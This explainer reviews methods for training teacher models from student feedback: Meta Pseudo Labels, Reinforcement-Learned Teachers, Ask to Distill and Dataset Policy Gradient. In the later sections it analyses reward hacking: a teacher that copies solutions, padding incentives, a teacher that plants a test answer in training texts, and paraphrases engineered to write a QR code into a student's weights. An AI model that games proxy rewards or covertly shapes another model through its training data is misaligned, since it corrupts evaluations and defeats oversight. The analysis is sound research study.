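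The closest comparison is Noisy Student, an earlier method that trains the same network on the same unlabelled images but with a frozen teacher. It scored 88.4%, 1.8 points lower. On ImageNet-ReaL, which scores the models against reassessed labels, the gap was much smaller, with 91.02% for Meta Pseudo Labels and 90.55% for Noisy Student. Part of the 1.8-point gap may therefore come from fitting quirks of ImageNet's original labels, though the gap between any two strong models will also shrink as they near a test's maximum score.

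### How much of the gain comes from the feedback

The record run can't answer this, because it differed from Noisy Student in more than the feedback. The teacher had its two extra losses, and the images were slightly larger. A cheaper version of the method gives a cleaner test. Pham and colleagues trained a large teacher, froze it, and stored its predictions. A small five-layer network then adjusted those predictions before the student saw them, and only this small network learned from the student's feedback. They compared it with Noisy Student in their own code, and describe the adapting teacher as the only difference:

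| Dataset | Labelled data only | Frozen teacher | Teacher with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 84.49% | 85.81% | 86.87% |
| CIFAR-10 | 97.18% | 98.22% | 98.56% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 98.17% | 98.71% | 98.78% |

In single runs on ImageNet, the frozen teacher added 1.3 points and the feedback another 1.1, a little under half of the total gain. On CIFAR-10, feedback accounts for about a quarter of the gain. The SVHN difference is within the spread between runs. If a similar gain carried over to the record run, feedback would account for somewhat more than half of the 1.8-point lead over Noisy Student, but that is a guess, since the record run used different networks and images.

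The gains were larger when labels were scarce. With labels for 10% of ImageNet, a network trained with UDA alone reached 68.07% accuracy, while a student taught by a UDA-trained teacher with feedback reached 73.89%. About 0.6 points of the gain came from the student's final training on labelled images. Some of the rest could come from having a second network learn from the first one's labels, since the UDA baseline had no student. The benefit levelled off as the number of labels increased.

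The feedback also helped without unlabelled data. Meta Pseudo Labels raised accuracy from 82.14% to 83.71% using the same 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images to teach the student and to score it for the feedback, without the usual image distortions. The teacher softened the correct labels in whatever way helped the student, which worked better than softening them by a fixed amount (82.21%).

### The same feedback in text classifiers

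Distillation suits this method because it already trains a small student on a larger teacher's probabilities. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Teach with Student Feedback*, alternate a "course" step, in which the student learns from the teacher's probabilities, with an "exam" step, in which the student's loss on labelled examples updates the teacher. The probabilities are continuous, so the gradient can pass through them without sampling. It reaches the teacher as one weight per class, which sets how strongly to raise or lower the teacher's probability for that class. A stop-gradient on these weights keeps the exam loss from updating the student but still lets the gradient reach the teacher.

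To save time, they assume that one step barely changes the student and compute the gradient of its evaluation loss at its old parameters, so the teacher learns from an estimate of the step's effect. They also use the training set both to train the student and to evaluate it. When the same example is used for both, the weight on the correct class is minus a squared gradient, which always raises the teacher's probability for that class. The feedback therefore pushes the teacher's labels towards certainty, much as ordinary supervised training does, with a strength that depends on the student.

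The teacher's labels sharpened over training. On MRPC, a task of judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, their average entropy fell from 0.26 in the first pass through the data to 0.03 in the third. The teacher's loss also included ordinary training on the correct answers, which sharpens labels too, so the experiment can't show how much of the fall came from the student's feedback.

The effect on students was small. Liu and colleagues distilled a 24-layer BERT, a language model from 2018, into a 4-layer version and tested it on seven tasks from GLUE, a benchmark of English text classification. Feedback raised the average test score from 70.8 to 71.3. On RTE, a small inference task, it produced the largest development-set gain, 2.9 points, but lowered the test score by 0.6 points.

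Ren, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring Instructions to Student's Learning Levels Boosts Knowledge Distillation*, object to giving every example in a batch the same feedback. They score each training example by its distillation influence, the dot product of the student's gradient on that example and the student's gradient on a validation batch after the step. This is $h$ without the step size, computed for each example, and it sets that example's weight in the teacher's loss. On MRPC, computing a gradient for each example took 117 minutes. Approximating the scores by evaluating the student at two slightly shifted sets of weights took 11 minutes, and the F1 score fell only from 90.7 to 90.4.

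Ren and colleagues' 6-layer student averaged 83.4 across six GLUE tasks, compared with 81.6 for ordinary distillation and 84.2 for its 12-layer teacher. However, the feedback came from GLUE's validation sets, which contain labelled examples that ordinary distillation didn't train on. When Ren and colleagues instead set aside 5% of the training data for feedback, the average, calculated the same way, was about 82.5, which halves the gain over ordinary distillation to 0.9 points. ProKT, a rival method that trains the teacher to stay close to the student's current predictions and uses no validation score, also averaged 82.5. Ren and colleagues consider the change of feedback data minor. They give no error bars, but on these averages, most of the advantage over the best rival depended on the extra labelled data.

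Ren and colleagues also tested Meta Distill, an earlier method whose teacher learns only from its student's validation loss after initial supervised training. On MNLI, a large inference task, the teacher's accuracy dropped quickly once this feedback replaced supervised training. The student's accuracy improved and then levelled off, but its validation loss rose later in training, even though each teacher update was meant to lower that loss on one batch after one student step. They attribute the rise to overfitting on hard or atypical examples. Their own teacher, which also trained on the correct answers, kept improving.

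## Reinforcement-Learned Teachers: explanations scored by a student that is not being trained

Meta Pseudo Labels has to train the student for a step before each update to the teacher. In 2025 the Tokyo research company Sakana AI introduced a method for language models that avoids this. Its Reinforcement-Learned Teachers (RLTs) receive problems with their solutions and write explanations. A second model with frozen weights, the student, takes each explanation as input, and the teacher's reward depends on the probability the student gives to the solution. Student training starts only after the teacher's training ends.

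Like AutoScaffold's students, a model rewarded only for correct answers learns nothing from problems it always fails. An RLT has the solution in its prompt and only has to supply the reasoning between question and solution. Its reward is also continuous, so 64 explanations of one problem will nearly always get different scores. Training can therefore start with a teacher that couldn't solve the problem itself.

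### The two parts of the reward

Let $q$ be the question, $s$ the solution and $t$ the teacher's explanation, and let $s_i$ and $t_j$ be individual words (strictly tokens, which can be parts of words). As before, $\pi_\phi$ stands for the teacher's probabilities and $p_\theta$ for the student's. One part of the reward measures how likely the student finds the solution after the explanation:

$$r_{\text{SS}} = \operatorname*{avg}_i \, \log p_\theta(s_i \mid q, t, s_{<i}) + \alpha \min_i \, \log p_\theta(s_i \mid q, t, s_{<i}).$$

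The average is high when the explanation makes the whole solution likely. The minimum adds weight to the solution's least likely word, so a word that the explanation failed to support still lowers the score noticeably in a long solution made mostly of easy words.

The other part measures how far the explanation strays from what the student might have written:

$$r_{\text{KL}} = \operatorname*{avg}_j \, D_j + \alpha \max_j \, D_j, \qquad D_j = D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\phi(\cdot \mid q, s, t_{<j}) \,\big\|\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid q, t_{<j})\big).$$

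The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_j$ is zero when teacher and student give the same probabilities for the next word, and it grows when the teacher favours words to which the student gives low probability. Only the teacher's probabilities depend on the solution, so $D_j$ is large for a step that wouldn't make sense to someone who hasn't seen the answer.

The full reward is $r_{\text{SS}} - \lambda\, r_{\text{KL}}$, with $\lambda = 3$ and $\alpha = 0.01$. The researchers chose these values to make the components roughly equal in size at the start of training, and report that small changes to them hardly affected the ranking of explanations. An explanation that lacks the required format or exceeds the length limit loses a further point.

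The teacher started as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and trained briefly on existing examples to learn the format. It then trained with GRPO for 125 steps, each using 1,024 explanations, 64 for each of 16 problems. The whole run scored 128,000 explanations of about 2,000 problems, drawn from a collection of just under 17,000 maths and coding problems. Learning to Teach trained a complete student for every reward, which would be impractical at this scale. Here, writing the explanations took more than 90% of the training time, and scoring them took little.

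### Reading an explanation and training on it

In *Reinforcement-Learned Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, the student that produces the reward never changes. It is a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that another company had already fine-tuned on reasoning examples, and the teacher's training uses it only to compute probabilities. Accounts of the method often get this wrong. DAIR.AI's summary describes the reward as coming from a student "trained on" the explanations, and Sakana AI's own announcement calls the arrangement a "feedback loop", which can be read the same way.

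The students in the results are different models from the one that scored the teacher's explanations. After training the teacher, the researchers froze it, had it explain all 17,000 problems, and trained fresh copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and its 32-billion-parameter version on the explanations. Those students' test scores were not used to train the teacher.

The reward therefore measures the effect of having an explanation in the student's input, but not the effect of training the student on it, which can be different. For example, if the question is whether 91 is prime, both "91 = 7 × 13" and an explanation that tries each small divisor in turn make the answer "no" almost certain. The short explanation may even score higher if the student already knows the factorisation. But only the longer one would help a student trained on it decide whether 119 is prime, and the reward doesn't measure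 that benefit.

The reward also scores each explanation separately. If 500 problems need the same trick, all 500 explanations of it get the full reward, although a student might learn it from the first twenty.

### Why the teacher would otherwise copy the solution

If $r_{\text{SS}}$ were the only reward, the teacher could easily score well by writing out the solution as its explanation. The student would then assign the solution a probability near 1, because language models readily repeat text in their input.

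A simplified version of the reward shows how the penalty changes this. Treat the explanation and solution as single units, drop the minimum and maximum terms, and suppose the teacher can represent any distribution over explanations. The objective is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{t \sim \pi}\left[\log p_\theta(s \mid q, t)\right] - \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(t) \,\big\|\, p_\theta(t \mid q)\big),$$

and the distribution that maximises it is

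$$\pi^*(t) \propto p_\theta(t \mid q)\; p_\theta(s \mid q, t)^{1/\lambda}.$$

The ideal teacher samples from explanations the student could have written by itself, and gives more weight to those that lead to the solution. At $\lambda = 1$, its distribution is the one Bayes' rule gives for the student's own explanations, conditional on the solution following from them.

Suppose there are only three possible explanations. The student would write a copy of the solution 0.1% of the time, a proper working 10% of the time and a muddle 89.9% of the time. The solution has probability 0.99 after the copy, 0.5 after the working and 0.05 after the muddle. The ideal teacher's choices depend heavily on $\lambda$:

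| Penalty strength $\lambda$ | Copy | Working | Muddle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 8.8% | 90.8% | 0.4% |
| 1 | 1.0% | 52.1% | 46.9% |
| 3 | 0.2% | 19.3% | 80.5% |

The teacher copies the solution when the penalty is too weak and writes whatever the student would have written anyway when it is too strong. The method's setting of $\lambda = 3$ doesn't correspond to the bottom row, because the real reward averages over words. If the explanation is ten times as long as the solution, averaging divides the explanation's total penalty by ten relative to the solution score, so the effective strength is about 0.3.

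The same arithmetic rewards the teacher for padding. In an average over $n$ words, the hardest step has weight $1/n$, so adding filler that both models predict easily reduces that weight. The maximum term limits this effect by giving the hardest step an extra weight of 0.01 at any length. In a 5,000-word explanation, that is 50 times its weight in the average.

The researchers tested both parts by training new teachers without them. Without the penalty, the teacher learned to repeat the solution, and its explanations became far shorter. For a problem asking how many sheets of paper are needed to print $N$ pages double-sided, its explanation was the text of the finished solution, including the headings and code. A student trained on such explanations averaged 34.1% across three benchmarks, down from 39.2% before training. The student had probably learned to skip its working and go straight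 to a polished answer.

This is the clearest case so far of a teacher optimizing a proxy reward at its student's expense. In Krueger and colleagues' terms, the solution score contains an incentive to copy, which reinforcement learning revealed within a short run. A reward based on a trained student's performance on unseen problems would have discouraged copying, since copying produced a worse student.

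Removing the minimum and maximum terms did less harm. The explanations grew to almost twice the length of the DeepSeek-R1 reasoning used for comparison, while the normal RLT's were 39% longer than that reasoning. On the paper problem, the teacher found the formula $(N+1)/2$, rounded down, and then repeatedly checked the one-page document. Its student averaged 47.4%, compared with 49.5% under the full reward.

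### How good the explanations were

The main comparison was with reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters, and then cleaned up by another language model. Both datasets used the same questions and solutions, so only the reasoning between them differed. The scores below are averages over AIME 2024 (a mathematics competition), MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions):

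| Student's training data | 7B student | 32B student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.2% | 53.2% |
| 1,000 processed R1 traces | 42.4% | 65.6% |
| 1,000 RLT explanations | 47.4% | 71.4% |
| 17,000 processed R1 traces | 46.6% | 71.5% |
| 17,000 RLT explanations | 49.5% | 73.2% |

For the larger datasets, Sakana AI's announcement gives 26.3% against 18.9% for the small student and 37.6% against 34.4% for the large one. These figures match, within rounding, the students' relative improvement over their untrained versions, and are not accuracies.

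The small student's 2.9-point lead comes from very few questions. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so 23.3% against 20.0% is seven correct answers against six, and that one problem accounts for 1.1 of the 2.9 points. The lead is four problems out of 500 on MATH-500 and about nine out of 198 on GPQA Diamond. Each student answered each question once, so a rerun could easily shift the results by this much.

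RLT explanations came out ahead in all four pairings, which is better evidence than any single pairing, and the gaps are larger with 1,000 examples. The leads were smaller in further tests on coding and olympiad problems, and the small student's coding average was lower with RLT data (34.6% against 36.1%).

The claim that "a 7B teacher beats R1" also overstates what the small model did alone. Before reinforcement learning, it had trained on examples from the processed R1 dataset. It was also given finished solutions to explain, and the researchers acknowledge that for problems without solutions, a small RLT might again need larger models to provide them.

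A separate experiment compared RLTs with a teacher of the same size, a 7B model trained to solve problems correctly. The researchers used that teacher's reasoning to prepare a fresh copy of the model for a second round of reinforcement learning, a step called cold-starting. After the second round, the copy averaged 38.6%, slightly below the untrained model's 39.2%. Cleaning up the reasoning with GPT-4.1 mini raised this to 43.9%. With RLT explanations as the starting data, the model scored 49.5% before the second round and 50.5% after it.

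The gap of almost 12 points is too large to be explained by a few questions. However, the teachers had different rewards, and only one was given the solution while the other had to find it, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of a student-based score from the benefit of having the solution.

A test without reinforcement learning gives better evidence for the score itself. The researchers had the teacher write 16 explanations of each problem before its reinforcement learning phase, then ranked them by reward. They put the top-ranked explanations in one dataset, the second-ranked in another, and so on, and trained a student on each of the 16 datasets. A dataset's rank correlated with its student's performance at over 0.89. The best dataset produced 90% of the gain from R1's reasoning, which would put its student at about 46%. Reinforcement learning therefore added perhaps only three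 or four points over picking the best of 16 explanations.

The correlation is less reassuring than it looks, for two reasons. First, each dataset averages over thousands of problems, which removes most of the noise, so a high correlation between datasets doesn't mean that the reward picks the better of two explanations of one problem. Second, the explanations came from a teacher that had not yet trained on the reward, and such a teacher rarely produces the extreme texts that optimisation finds. A score can rank ordinary explanations sensibly and still give its highest value to a terrible one, as the copying teacher illustrates.

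The RLT's skill carried over to countdown, a task it had not trained on, in which a model must combine a few numbers with basic arithmetic to reach a target. Reinforcement learning directly on countdown problems brought a 7B model to 50.8%. A student trained only on the original maths and coding problems, using R1's reasoning, scored 49.2%, and the two solved almost the same problems. A student trained on the RLT's explanations of 16,000 countdown solutions beat both. The RLT again had the solutions, unlike the directly trained model, so the result is mainly evidence of how widely the ability to explain a given solution transfers.

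### Other scores that train no student

Other researchers have rewarded teachers without changing a student's weights. Ge, Li and Huang (2025), in *WST*, reward a small teacher when its instructions improve a larger model's answers. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Should Teachers Be Prepared?*, train a teacher to finish solutions that a student began. *Ask to Distill*, whose item-by-item scoring came up earlier, rewards questions on which a frozen student and a frozen teacher disagree. These rewards contain different amounts of the teacher's effect on the student:

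| Method | What earns the reward | Influence on the student in the reward |
|---|---|---|
| RLT | The known solution becomes likely after the explanation | The explanation's effect while in the input |
| Ge and colleagues | The student's answers improve | The instructions' effect while in the input |
| Ma and colleagues | The teacher's own final answer is correct | None |
| *Ask to Distill* | Teacher and student disagree along the student's answer | The answer that the question draws out, with no measure of improvement |

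### Instructions for a larger model

Ge and colleagues' teacher has 0.5 or 1.5 billion parameters and their student 7 or 8 billion. The student answers a question $K$ times with the teacher's instructions in its prompt, and the reward is

$$r = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} g(m_k) - b_q,$$

where $g(m_k)$ is the grade of answer $m_k$ and $b_q$ is the student's average grade over ten attempts without instructions. A positive reward means that the instructions helped. The subtraction makes the number easier to read but shouldn't change the training, because GRPO compares instructions for the same question and $b_q$ is the same for all of them.

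This reward is closer than the RLT's to what a user would care about, because it is based on answers the student actually writes. It also does not penalize the teacher for giving the answer away. If the small teacher solves the problem and puts the result in its instructions, it gets the full reward when the student copies that result. This is harmless when the aim is a better answer now, but it makes the reward useless as a measure of what the student could learn.

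Ge and colleagues report improvements of 98% on MATH-500 and 45% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. These seem to be relative gains, so going from 30% to about 59% would count as a 98% improvement. On GSM8K, their method did not beat every baseline for the maths-specialised student. Instructions from much larger untrained models sometimes made the student worse, which fits the idea that solving and teaching are separate skills.

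The paper also reports a 134% gain on HH-RLHF, a dataset for helpful and harmless behaviour, as graded by two small reward models. This percentage is hard to interpret because the reward score has no natural zero. The teacher may also have learned to produce whatever those two models score highly.

### Practice on the student's unfinished work

Ma and colleagues' method adapts a teacher to its student without a student-based reward. It prepares the teacher for on-policy distillation, where the student writes the text and the teacher corrects it. A teacher that solves problems well may still do badly when it must continue somebody else's half-finished and possibly mistaken reasoning.

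They collected solutions from a student with 1.7 billion parameters and cut them off at various points. A teacher with 4 billion parameters then had to carry on from each cut, without changing what came before, and earned a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. A control teacher trained on the same pool of problems from the beginning. Both then froze and taught the student. In one version of the teaching, the teacher also took over the writing for short stretches when it would have stopped to reconsider and the student would not. The table gives average accuracy over eight maths benchmarks:

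| Teacher | Solving alone | Continuing student's work | Student, corrections only | Student, with takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.80% | 53.66% | 39.96% | 45.33% |
| Trained from the start of problems | 61.60% | 54.15% | 39.37% | 45.35% |
| Trained on student's unfinished work | 60.20% | 56.70% | 41.26% | 47.65% |

Training on whole problems made the teacher 3.8 points better at solving them but made no useful difference to the student. The teacher trained on the student's work was worse at solving problems than the other trained teacher, but its student did about 2 points better in both versions. The lead with takeovers remained over three training runs with different random seeds (47.37% against 45.17% on average). The same teacher helped a smaller student whose work it had never seen, which scored 30.80% against 29.64% for the best rival method.

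The teacher continues unfinished solutions written by the student, but its reward does not depend on its effect on the student. Those solutions date from before distillation and never changed, so the teacher's updates would have been the same if no student had been trained. As with the self-trained generator of Li, Zhao and colleagues, the student therefore gained from a better teacher that had not been rewarded for teaching.

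### Questions that expose a gap

*Ask to Distill* also prepares material for on-policy distillation, but it trains a model that writes the questions. A frozen student answers each question, and a frozen teacher computes its own probabilities at every position of that answer. The score for position $j$ is

$$u_j = \min\left(\frac{\delta_j}{\delta_{\text{ref}}},\, 1\right)\omega_j.$$

Here $\delta_j$ is the divergence between the two models' probabilities over their most likely next words, $\delta_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed scale, and $\omega_j$ is the probability that the teacher gives to the student's top candidates. $\omega_j$ serves much the same purpose as the RLT's penalty: a correction towards a word the student already gives some probability counts for more than one towards a word it gives almost none.

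The question's reward is the sum of these scores divided by a power of the answer's length, minus penalties for long answers and for questions that resemble others in the batch. The researchers expected that, without these adjustments, the question writer could increase its reward by eliciting longer answers or by repeating one high-reward kind of question. Removing any one of three parts (the factor $\omega_j$, the length penalty or the diversity penalty) lowered the final student's accuracy on each of three AIME sets by 2.1 to 6.6 points.

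A 1.7-billion-parameter student averaged 46.2% on six maths benchmarks with questions from the trained writer, 43.0% with real questions, and 41.1% with questions from the same writer before it was trained. On coding tasks, the method also gave the best average for all three student–teacher pairs, though one student did worse with a stronger teacher (35.7%) than with a weaker one (39.6%).

The reward uses the size of the gap to predict how much the student will improve, but does not measure the improvement itself. To test this prediction, the researchers gave the student one training step on each of 1,500 existing questions, starting from the same student each time, and measured how much closer it came to the teacher on a separate set of questions. The rank correlation between a question's average score per word and this gain was 0.75, which fell to 0.40 after controlling for answer length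 and the student's success rate and uncertainty. Questions in the top fifth by score produced 2.15 times the gain of those in the bottom fifth.

The score matched the results of full training runs less closely. Students were trained on five sets of questions, ranked from lowest to highest score. Their results rose from 41.06% for the bottom set to 43.49% for the fourth, then fell to 43.11% for the top one. The score seems a decent guide for ordinary questions. But as with the RLT's sixteen datasets, the test didn't use questions that a model had written to maximise the score, and a proxy is most likely to fail on those.

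The researchers also repeated the process, replacing the frozen student with the newly trained one before each round of question writing. On three coding benchmarks, the first round raised the student's score from 29.0% to 40.5%, and two more rounds added only half a point. The researchers suggest that useful disagreement gets harder to find as the student approaches its teacher.

When the process is repeated, the student's training affects later rewards. The better the first round's questions teach, the smaller the remaining gap, and the less reward the question writer can get in the second round. A writer rewarded for its total over all rounds would gain by leaving some of the gap open. In this system, the policy gradient credits each question only with its own score in its own round, so it does not train the writer to do this.

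## Dataset Policy Gradient: rewarding each training text for its effect on the trained model

A Reinforcement-Learned Teacher gets its reward from a student that reads each explanation without training on it. Dataset Policy Gradient (DPG), which Thrush and colleagues at Stanford introduced in April 2026, instead trains a student on the teacher's texts, then computes how much each text contributed to a chosen measurement of the trained student. This can be any differentiable measurement, even one unrelated to how well the student performs.

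### One round of the method

The teacher is a text generator, the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 Instruct. Its prompt contains a Wikipedia article and an instruction to rephrase it while keeping all of its content. Each update of the generator has five steps:

1. The generator writes four rephrasings of each article in a batch, none longer than 128 tokens (roughly 100 words).
2. A fresh copy of the student trains on all the rephrasings. The code multiplies each text's loss by a weight, and every weight is 1, so this is ordinary training.
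3. The trained student gets a score on the chosen metric.
4. A backward pass through the student's training gives the derivative of the metric with respect to each text's weight. This is the rate at which the metric would rise if that text counted slightly more.
5. The derivative becomes the text's reward. GRPO compares the four rephrasings of each article and raises the probability of those with above-average rewards.

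The trained student is then thrown away, and the next round starts from the original one.

This derivative exists because the weights are continuous, even though text is not, and the generator's update needs only its value. The backward pass uses an algorithm from *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, which made such derivatives practical to compute for language models. The computation still takes much more compute than training the student once, because it runs a backward pass over a backward pass and has no equivalent of the specialised software that speeds up ordinary training. The student's training must also be smooth, so that a small change in the weights has a predictable effect on the outcome. The compute required limited Thrush and colleagues to differentiating through at most 96 training steps when the student was GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and only one step when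 it was the larger Llama model.

### Two texts and one student step

With a single step of plain gradient descent, the reward is easy to compute by hand. Let $\theta$ be the student's parameters, $\eta$ the step size, $g_i$ the gradient of the student's loss on text $i$, and $w_i$ that text's weight. The student moves to

$$\theta' = \theta - \eta \sum_i w_i\, g_i,$$

and the derivative of the metric $R$ with respect to one weight is

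$$\frac{\partial R(\theta')}{\partial w_i} = -\eta\, \nabla R(\theta')^\top g_i.$$

A text gets a positive reward if training on it moves the student's parameters in a direction that raises the metric. Suppose the student has two parameters, the step size is 0.1, and the gradient of the metric is $(2, -1)$, so the metric rises with the first parameter and falls with the second. Text A has the loss gradient $(-1, 0)$, so training on it raises the first parameter, and its reward is $-0.1 \times (-2) = +0.2$. Text B has the loss gradient $(0, -1)$, so training on it raises the second parameter, and its reward is $-0.1 \times 1 = -0.1$. If both are rephrasings of the same article, GRPO subtracts their average reward of 0.05, which leaves $+0.15$ for text A and $-0.15$ for text B, so the teacher becomes more likely to generate text A and less likely to generate text B.

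This is the same quantity as the feedback in Meta Pseudo Labels, except that the goal is to raise a metric rather than lower a loss. Meta Pseudo Labels gives a whole batch of labels one shared number, but here each text gets its own, which removes most of the noise that makes using one reward per dataset so compute-intensive. In the earlier example with 10,000 candidates, the derivatives from a single student would give the effect of every example in its training set.

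### What the theorem covers

DPG aims to raise the expected score of a student trained on the generator's texts. It can use the derivative with respect to a text's weight as that text's reward because doubling the text's probability has the same average effect on the student as doubling its weight instead.

Let $p$ be a frozen copy of the generator $\pi_\phi$. Draw the texts from $p$ and give text $x_i$ the weight $w_i = \pi_\phi(x_i)/p(x_i)$. At the moment of copying, all the weights are 1. By the chain rule, the gradient of the student's expected score at that moment is

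$$\mathbb{E}_{D \sim p}\left[\sum_i \frac{\partial R}{\partial w_i}\, \frac{\nabla \pi_\phi(x_i)}{p(x_i)}\right] = \mathbb{E}_{D \sim \pi_\phi}\left[\sum_i \frac{\partial R}{\partial w_i}\, \nabla \log \pi_\phi(x_i)\right].$$

The right-hand side is a policy gradient in which each text's reward is the derivative with respect to its weight. The identity is exact, but only for a student trained on reweighted texts, not resampled ones. Resampling gives the same average gradient but a different amount of noise. For example, suppose a text has probability 1% and a gradient of size 1. If its probability doubles, it contributes 0.02 to both the mean gradient and the mean square. If its weight doubles instead, it contributes the same amount to the mean but 0.04 to the mean square.

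Thrush and colleagues prove that this difference has a limited effect. For a student that takes $T$ steps of size $\eta$ on batches of $B$ texts, the gap between the ideal gradient and the one they use is at most of order

$$\eta^{1/4} B^{-1/2} + \sqrt{\eta T}.$$

The approximation is therefore good when batches are large and the student's weights don't move far. The proof treats the student's training as a random path. Two paths with the same average direction and slightly different noise end near each other, so the two students have similar expected scores. Smooth functions that are close throughout a neighbourhood also have similar slopes in the middle of it, which gives the bound on the gradients.

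The theorem assumes that the student trains by plain gradient descent on a convex (bowl-shaped) loss, but neural networks don't have convex losses. The variant of the method that used plain gradient descent also mostly failed in the experiments, while the one that worked used Adam, an optimiser that rescales each parameter's step. Thrush and colleagues conjecture that a similar bound holds for Adam but haven't proved it. The theorem makes the method look reasonable, but the evidence that it works has to come from the experiments.

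### Patterns in GPT-2's weights

In the first three experiments, the metric depended only on the student's output weights, the last matrix in GPT-2. Each entry of this matrix links one internal activation to one item in the model's vocabulary.

One goal was to embed a QR code of 21 by 21 squares in the trained model's weights. The researchers assigned each square to one entry in a corner of the matrix. The metric rose when entries for squares of one colour increased and entries for squares of the other colour decreased. To read the code, they subtracted GPT-2's original weights from the trained ones and kept only the signs of the differences.

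Each generator update used 96 student steps with 1,024 texts per step, or 98,304 rephrasings. After 200 updates, and about 20 million rephrasings, training GPT-2 on the generator's output produced a code that a phone could scan. The experiment ran only once because of its cost, and it had no separate check on articles the generator had not seen during training. QR codes include error correction, so a scannable code may still have some wrong squares.

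Paraphrases of Wikipedia could do this because the change they had to make was tiny. The student's step size was five millionths, so 96 steps could move a weight by only about 0.0005. When a model trains to predict the next word, the gradient on the entry linking activation $j$ to vocabulary item $v$ is the activation's value times the model's error on $v$, which is the probability it gave $v$, minus 1 if $v$ came next. Each word choice therefore changes many entries slightly. A paraphrase leaves many word choices open, so each of nearly 100,000 texts can be worded to push the weights slightly in the right direction.

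Subliminal learning works best when teacher and student start from the same model. Here the generator was a Llama model and the student was GPT-2, so the effect must have come from the training signal.

Thrush and colleagues compared versions of the method on a smaller pattern, the number 67 drawn in 42 squares, to keep the compute manageable. They computed the reward through 96, 8 or 1 student steps, with 40, 480 or 3,840 generator updates respectively, so that every version used the same total of about 3.9 million texts. They then tested each generator by training GPT-2 for 96 steps on its rephrasings of new articles. With Adam, the multi-step versions did best. Only the 96-step version got all 42 squares right; its first run came close, and a second run with a different sample of articles succeeded. The number of steps was only weakly linked to the final result, though results were steadier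 with more steps.

For the third metric, the generator had to lower the norm of the whole output matrix (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). Only the versions with Adam made reasonable progress, and the one-step version soon stopped improving. All the changes were small, since 96 short steps can't lower the norm of a large matrix by much.

Two alternatives failed on both the 67 and the matrix-size tasks. One used plain gradient descent for the student, with up to 14 step sizes tried for each task. The other gave each dataset a single reward.

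### Why the optimiser matters

For a single step of Adam, the reward is no longer a simple dot product. Adam's first step moves each parameter by nearly the same distance, whatever the size of its gradient, in the direction set by the gradient's sign. One text can therefore change a parameter's move only if the batch's gradient on that parameter is close to zero. With the smoothing constants that Thrush and colleagues used, a parameter whose batch gradient is almost exactly zero is about 30,000 times as sensitive to a given text as one whose batch gradient is 0.001.

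The Adam reward therefore gives most credit to texts that settle which way a parameter moves when that is otherwise unclear, and the plain dot product ignores this. That may be why the dot product did so badly for students that would train with Adam, but the experiments show only that the optimiser matters, not why. The result also matters for methods that need less compute because they estimate a text's influence by a dot product of gradients, including the example scores that Ren and colleagues used in distillation. Those estimates can still be good enough for choosing among existing examples, but a generator trained on them for hundreds of updates will exploit their errors.

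### A new language and a 32-character code

The remaining experiments used Llama 3.2 Instruct as both generator and student, with one student step per update. Each of their metrics has an obvious best response, so the generator's texts can be compared with it.

In one experiment, the metric was the student's loss on short story passages from LAMBADA, translated into German, Spanish, French or Italian. LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict a passage's last word. Neither the prompt nor the articles contained anything in those languages. After 120 updates with Adam rewards, a language model classified the generator's output as being in the right language in all four cases.

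Thrush and colleagues then trained students on 10 million tokens of each generator's text, about 76 times as much as in the single step used to compute each reward. The table gives the students' perplexity on passages not used in the metric. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better.

| Extra training text | German | Spanish | French | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
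| None | 133.9 | 204.3 | 89.2 | 129.3 |
| Generator before its training | 141.0 | 218.4 | 97.3 | 145.0 |
| Generator with Adam rewards | 64.0 | 31.1 | 33.1 | 43.1 |
| Generator with plain gradient descent rewards | 98.7 | 53.6 | 47.8 | 86.9 |
| Generator rewarded by a language classifier | 127.7 | 368.0 | 91.2 | 211.2 |
| Real passages from the benchmark | 43.8 | 17.9 | 21.9 | 29.9 |

Texts from the generator with Adam rewards gave most of the improvement that real data did, and they also helped the base version of Llama 3.2, which they weren't optimised for. Surprisingly, texts from the generator with plain gradient descent rewards cut the student's Spanish perplexity by almost three quarters, even though that generator never switched to the right language. It had learned something useful from its reward, perhaps the style of the passages, so the researchers' summary that plain gradient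 descent didn't work is too strong for this task.

Samples from the Spanish run suggest that the style changed before the language there too. Given a short biography of an Armenian politician, the generator was writing English dialogue about him by update 59, a mixture of English and Spanish by update 89, and a Spanish story by update 119.

The language classifier rewarded each text for the probability that it was Spanish. The generator briefly wrote Spanish, then kept repeating a phrase about "the year". A classifier can give repetitive text a high score, but training on such text makes a student worse at predicting stories, so a reward based on the student's loss doesn't favour it for long. Rewards for similarity to the benchmark passages, measured by text embeddings (numerical summaries of a text's meaning) or by the number of character edits between texts, didn't produce the right language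 either.

In the last experiment, the metric was the student's loss on one arbitrary 32-character identifier. The best response is to write the identifier, but at first none of the generator's texts contained any of it. Because the reward was graded, a text that made the student slightly better at predicting such a string received a slightly higher reward than the others. By update 109, a sample consisted of zeros in the format of an identifier. By update 159, the samples contained long stretches of the final string, and by update 209 they began with the whole string, followed by an unrelated maths problem. Plain gradient descent failed on this task, as did the single reward per dataset mentioned earlier.

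This is a working example of a teacher putting test answers in its training texts. A single test score gives the teacher very little information per student, but here each run returned 1,024 separate rewards, and the teacher found a 128-bit string in about 200 updates. The story experiment needed a separate test set to check whether the student had learned more than the passages in the metric, and the results showed that it had.

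### What the reward left out

The prompt told the generator to preserve the article's meaning, but the reward did not measure whether it did. Thrush and colleagues also set the usual penalty for drifting from the original generator to zero. The resulting texts varied with the metric. For the number 67, they still read as slightly clumsy biographies at the end of training. For the matrix size, a sample from the eight-step version was already incoherent by update 48 of 120. The biographies became fiction under the story metric and a string of characters under the last one.

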